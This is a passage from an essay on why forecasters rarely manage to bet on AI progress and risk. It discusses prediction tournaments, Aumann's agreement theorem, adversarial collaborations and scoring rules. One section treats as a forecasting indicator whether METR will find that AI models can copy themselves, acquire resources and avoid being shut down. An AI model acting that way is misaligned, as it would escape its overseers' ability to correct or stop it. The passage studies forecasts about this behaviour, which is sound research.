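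This largely explains why Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed most about the last few years before superintelligence, had trouble finding a bet. It also fits two bets that came easily, both between people who disagreed about the next few years. Vitor thought image generators lacked something that would take a long time to add, while Alexander expected a fix within months. Caplan expected AI to earn a C on his exams in 2023, and Barnett was more impressed by how fast the grades were rising.

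### The disagreement is about an event nobody can collect on

Some people disagree sharply only about events so bad that the winner of a bet couldn't be paid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts).

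In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a later panel about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Either side could collect on a bet about this event, but the two groups hardly disagree about it, and the superforecasters are the more pessimistic group. The two surveys are four years apart, so the comparison is rough.

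Paying the pessimist in advance makes it possible to collect on a bet about extinction, but a pessimist who turns out to be right still gets no credit, because nobody is left to see the result. This obstacle matters a lot for extinction, but it can't explain why so few people bet on coding, investment or economic growth, where everybody expects to be around for the result.

### One view is spread out and the other is narrow

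Yudkowsky expected surprises but didn't know which ones, so he gave a fairly low probability to any particular surprise. Christiano had a much narrower range of expectations. When two such people discuss one event at a time, each event seems too unlikely to both of them to be worth a bet.

Suppose there are 20 possible breakthroughs in the next three years, and at most one of them will happen. The person with the spread-out view gives each a 2.5% chance, and the person with the narrow view gives each 1%. They differ by 1.5 percentage points on any one breakthrough, but by 30 on whether any of the 20 will happen, because their totals are 50% and 20%. The person with the spread-out view should expect about 0.32 bits of evidence from learning whether any of them happened, roughly 28 times the 0.012 bits from learning whether a particular one did.

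Barnett and Besiroglu's offer let someone who expected fast progress bet without saying which two of the seven milestones AI would reach. But somebody has to list the milestones beforehand, and a real surprise may not be among them. A general test, such as Karnofsky's count of fourfold jumps, catches more surprises but needs a lot of data.

### Both sides follow the same trend

Yudkowsky predicted that he and Christiano would both look up the trend and give the same answer. That would usually have been sensible. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions from its 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Someone with unusual views about 2050 should therefore usually make a conventional forecast for next year.

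In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the year-end figure is far above both medians, both groups will have been wrong, and neither will have done meaningfully better than the other.

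Agreement about trends is an obstacle to betting only between people who have checked them. Barnett and Besiroglu made their bet partly because they hadn't extended the trend in computing power. If they had, they would probably have offered different terms or no bet at all. Some of the clearest results in the table may therefore come from bets that careful forecasters would have turned down.

### The proxy drifts, and good terms take time

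Even when two people find a measurable outcome they disagree about, it may stop reflecting what they care about before the bet's deadline. The Turing test was supposed to measure intelligence, but language models did well on it partly by making human-like mistakes.

A small detail in the wording can have the same effect. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The ruling follows the wording, but anyone who had bet that governments would soon step in could reasonably feel they had been right.

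Careful wording can prevent some of these problems, but it takes hours, and two people who have $4.50 to share have no financial reason to spend that time. Most bettors in the table had other reasons, such as publicity, curiosity or wanting to hold an opponent to a claim. MacAskill and Moll agreed on detailed terms within two days, largely because an official statistic already measured what they disagreed about. Turner and Soares would first have had to define what makes an AI "tool-like", and most of their dispute was about that definition.

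### Theorems that say rational people shouldn't bet

There is also a theoretical argument that sensible people should rarely bet against each other. It starts with a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people must have the same current probabilities if they have identical priors and if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge.

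Two people have identical priors if they would give the same probabilities when given the same information. Their probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Suppose A and B both start at 50% on whether a new AI model will pass a test. Each then privately watches a separate trial run that has an 80% chance of matching the real result. A sees the model pass and moves to 80%, while B sees it fail and moves to 20%. They seem to have an excellent opportunity to bet.

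But when A offers to bet on a pass at even money, B can work out that A saw a success. The two trial runs cancel out, so B moves to 50%. If B still seems willing to bet on a failure, A can work out what B saw and also moves to 50%, so neither now expects to gain from the bet.

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a similar result for trade. Suppose people have the same priors, dislike risk, and have already made every trade that benefits them all, such as buying insurance. They then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a new trade, no new trade is worth making. A person who wants to sell must have information that favors selling, and a buyer who takes that into account no longer wants to buy.

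These theorems can't explain why Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to find a bet. Under Aumann's assumptions, they couldn't have kept disagreeing once they knew each other's views. AI researchers disagree openly for years, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

The assumption of a shared prior is the most doubtful, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* also calls it problematic. Christiano and Yudkowsky had seen mostly the same public evidence, but Christiano started from how technologies usually improve when many people work on them, while Yudkowsky started from the sudden success of humans compared with chimpanzees. People with different priors can know each other's probabilities exactly and still both expect to win a bet.

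Researchers also rarely have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. Yudkowsky said only that his probability of an AI winning Olympiad gold was at least 16%, and Marcus and Brundage asked readers not to infer their beliefs from their odds. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that whatever makes it hard for people to share data can also make it hard for them to learn one another's honest probabilities.

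The theorems do give a reason to be wary of an offered bet, since the person offering it may know more. Christiano thought he had lost the Olympiad bet partly because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast that looked most mistaken. The risk is greater with an opponent who works at an AI company and may already have used next year's model. An outsider offered a bet by such a person should ask for better odds or decline.

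### A two-month search for better indicators

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for a good indicator. In April and May 2023, 22 people searched much more systematically in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

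Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for indicators that would resolve by 2030.

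All the participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

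Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the remaining gap, since by the end each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from an earlier tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In 2022, specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much.

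The participants and organisers of the 2023 study proposed about 250 indicators. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and then four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

The best indicator was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It reduced expected disagreement more than any other indicator did for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The study's example is a typical pair called Blake and Yael.

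| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 points |
| Catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if METR doesn't find them | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two forecasts of METR's finding into a single probability of about 22%. At that probability, learning METR's result narrows the gap between Blake and Yael by an average of one point, to about 21.7 points. On the study's logarithmic measure, the indicator removes 5.35% of their disagreement. If METR finds these abilities, the gap will widen, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will barely change.

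### Why even the best indicator closed so little of the gap

A basic rule of probability keeps these figures small. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For Yael, that is:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

Yael therefore can't expect to become less worried on average. If Yael is right that METR has a 31.5% chance of finding these abilities, the average gap doesn't shrink. The one-point reduction comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability.

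The sceptics face the same limit. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concludes more generally that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less.

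The participants disagreed about many things that could happen before 2030. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic gave it 10%. They could quickly have written a bet on this. If the requirement came, the concerned side would gain three bits, and if it didn't, the sceptics would gain about 2.2. But the median person in each group would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe after either result, so the bet would have tested their understanding of American politics rather than their disagreement about catastrophe.

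Other popular indicators did equally badly. US growth above 4% a year had no value to the median person on either side, partly because participants weren't sure whether growth from AI would be a good or bad sign. The concerned group disagreed even about the finding on AI that copies itself. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would have been reassured that the tests had caught it in time.

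For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates by 2030. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The sceptics would give more weight to superforecasters becoming worried. Relying on trusted colleagues may be reasonable, since they might have seen new evidence, but it means that a bet on expert opinion would mostly persuade the side that chose the experts.

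The two groups agreed about more of the distant future than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about disasters short of extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

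The sceptics based their forecasts on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because precedent doesn't support them. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

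The study has limits. The organisers picked people who strongly disagreed, and the groups were so small that chance could explain much of the ranking of indicators. The organisers also didn't ask how people would react if several indicators happened together. Somebody may still find a better question, and the institute has invited people to try.

Opponents in other fields report changing their minds somewhat more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several respondents described studies that had shown when each side's intuition was correct. People who disagree about AI in 2100 can't run such a study, so they have only arguments and weak indicators.

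### Baskets of questions

If one question can't settle a dispute, the obvious remedy is to ask many. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show how much a set of questions can reveal and how easily an observer can overcount the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' gain |
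|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 bits |

If the four results were independent, the experts would gain six bits, which would multiply their weight relative to the superforecasters by about 65. But all four resulted from better language models. If they amounted to a single event, the gain would be one or two bits. The true figure is probably in between, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how each group expected the results to be related.

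The experts' advantage also disappears in the full set of 38 questions, which covers subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Experts did better on AI benchmarks, but both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, the experts more so. A basket of questions for the takeoff debate should therefore contain only those on which the two views differ, and their answers should depend on different causes. Revenue, the size of individual breakthroughs and the time from first demonstration to wide use would be a better mixture than four benchmarks.

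In 2021 Yudkowsky also suggested a kind of bet that could be settled at once. He thought he and Christiano would find it easier to bet if they couldn't see the graphs. Someone would tell them the values of some quantity for 2010 and 2011, and they would forecast the later values. This would stop them from both extending the same known trend. Yudkowsky recognized that they already knew too much about AI for this to work well there, but a third person could have picked obscure technologies. Such a test would show whether Christiano's expectation of smooth progress holds in general, though Yudkowsky could still argue that AI is an exception.

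### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, and can show which step in an argument two people disagree about. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid.

Suppose two people accept both figures but disagree about speed, with one giving rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 60%. If progress must be either slow or rapid, their overall forecasts of such a catastrophe are 3.6% and 6.8%. This very large disagreement about speed less than doubles the risk. The final forecasts of the groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 150, so most of their dispute must be about what happens once AI is powerful, which a bet on when powerful AI will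 arrive wouldn't test.

Conditional forecasts also let people commit in advance to changing their minds, as Christiano did before the Olympiad gold. The experts in the 2026 survey can use their own answers the same way once they know how fast AI has progressed by 2030. But a forecast for 2100 cannot be checked until then, so this method is better for locating a disagreement than for deciding who is right.

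### Named judges

A judge whom both sides trust can replace long definitions. Druggan and his opponent rely on Litt's opinion about mathematics, and Caplan and Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok. The institute uses a panel to decide whether AGI exists. More than half of the panellists must agree that a commercial AI system can outperform a professional who is better than about nine in ten of their peers. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

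Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. With a panel as judge, they could bet on AGI without years of argument over what the word means, but their forecasts are so close that they have almost nothing to bet on.

A panel also changes the question from what AI can do to what panellists will say about it. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, noticed that answers to a related question could be badly misread as probabilities. The question asked respondents what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid progress, in December 2030. Someone certain that 30% will choose rapid progress and 70% something slower would answer 30% for rapid progress, even though they give it no chance of winning the vote.

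Judges also need to be acceptable to both sides. One question in the 2023 study was whether there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Experts picked by the concerned group would decide. A yes would have cut that group's median forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. The best judges are probably people like Litt and Tabarrok, whom the other side has already agreed to trust.

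### Published probabilities

A forecaster who only publishes probabilities doesn't need an opponent or negotiated terms. Cotra, who wanted a spreadsheet of Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts in 2021, now publishes and scores her own on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In December 2024 she predicted that a year later the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue would be about $17 billion. It was $30.5 billion. Her forecasts for most benchmarks were slightly too optimistic.

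Her review shows why even a simple number needs a fixed source. The survey she used gave $4.5 billion as the starting revenue for 2024, but a friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was closer. Revenue grew almost sevenfold from the first figure but less than fivefold from the second, which would make her forecast only somewhat too low.

Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and it appears to have done so, since two Chinese companies got full marks in July. She gave only a 10% chance that by the end of the year a leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Under logarithmic scoring, a doubter who said 1% would outscore her by just 0.14 bits if the year ended without such automation, but she would outscore the doubter by 3.3 bits if it happened.

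Two views can be compared only if people who hold each one answer the same questions, because one person's list only shows how well that person did. The AI Digest, a forecasting project, runs a yearly survey that allows this comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research and capabilities surge as a result.

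The participants in the 2023 study have already answered the same questions, so scoring their answers will take no further negotiation. Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The scores should show which group better understood the first seven years, though the institute leaves open how much anyone should then trust that group about 2100.
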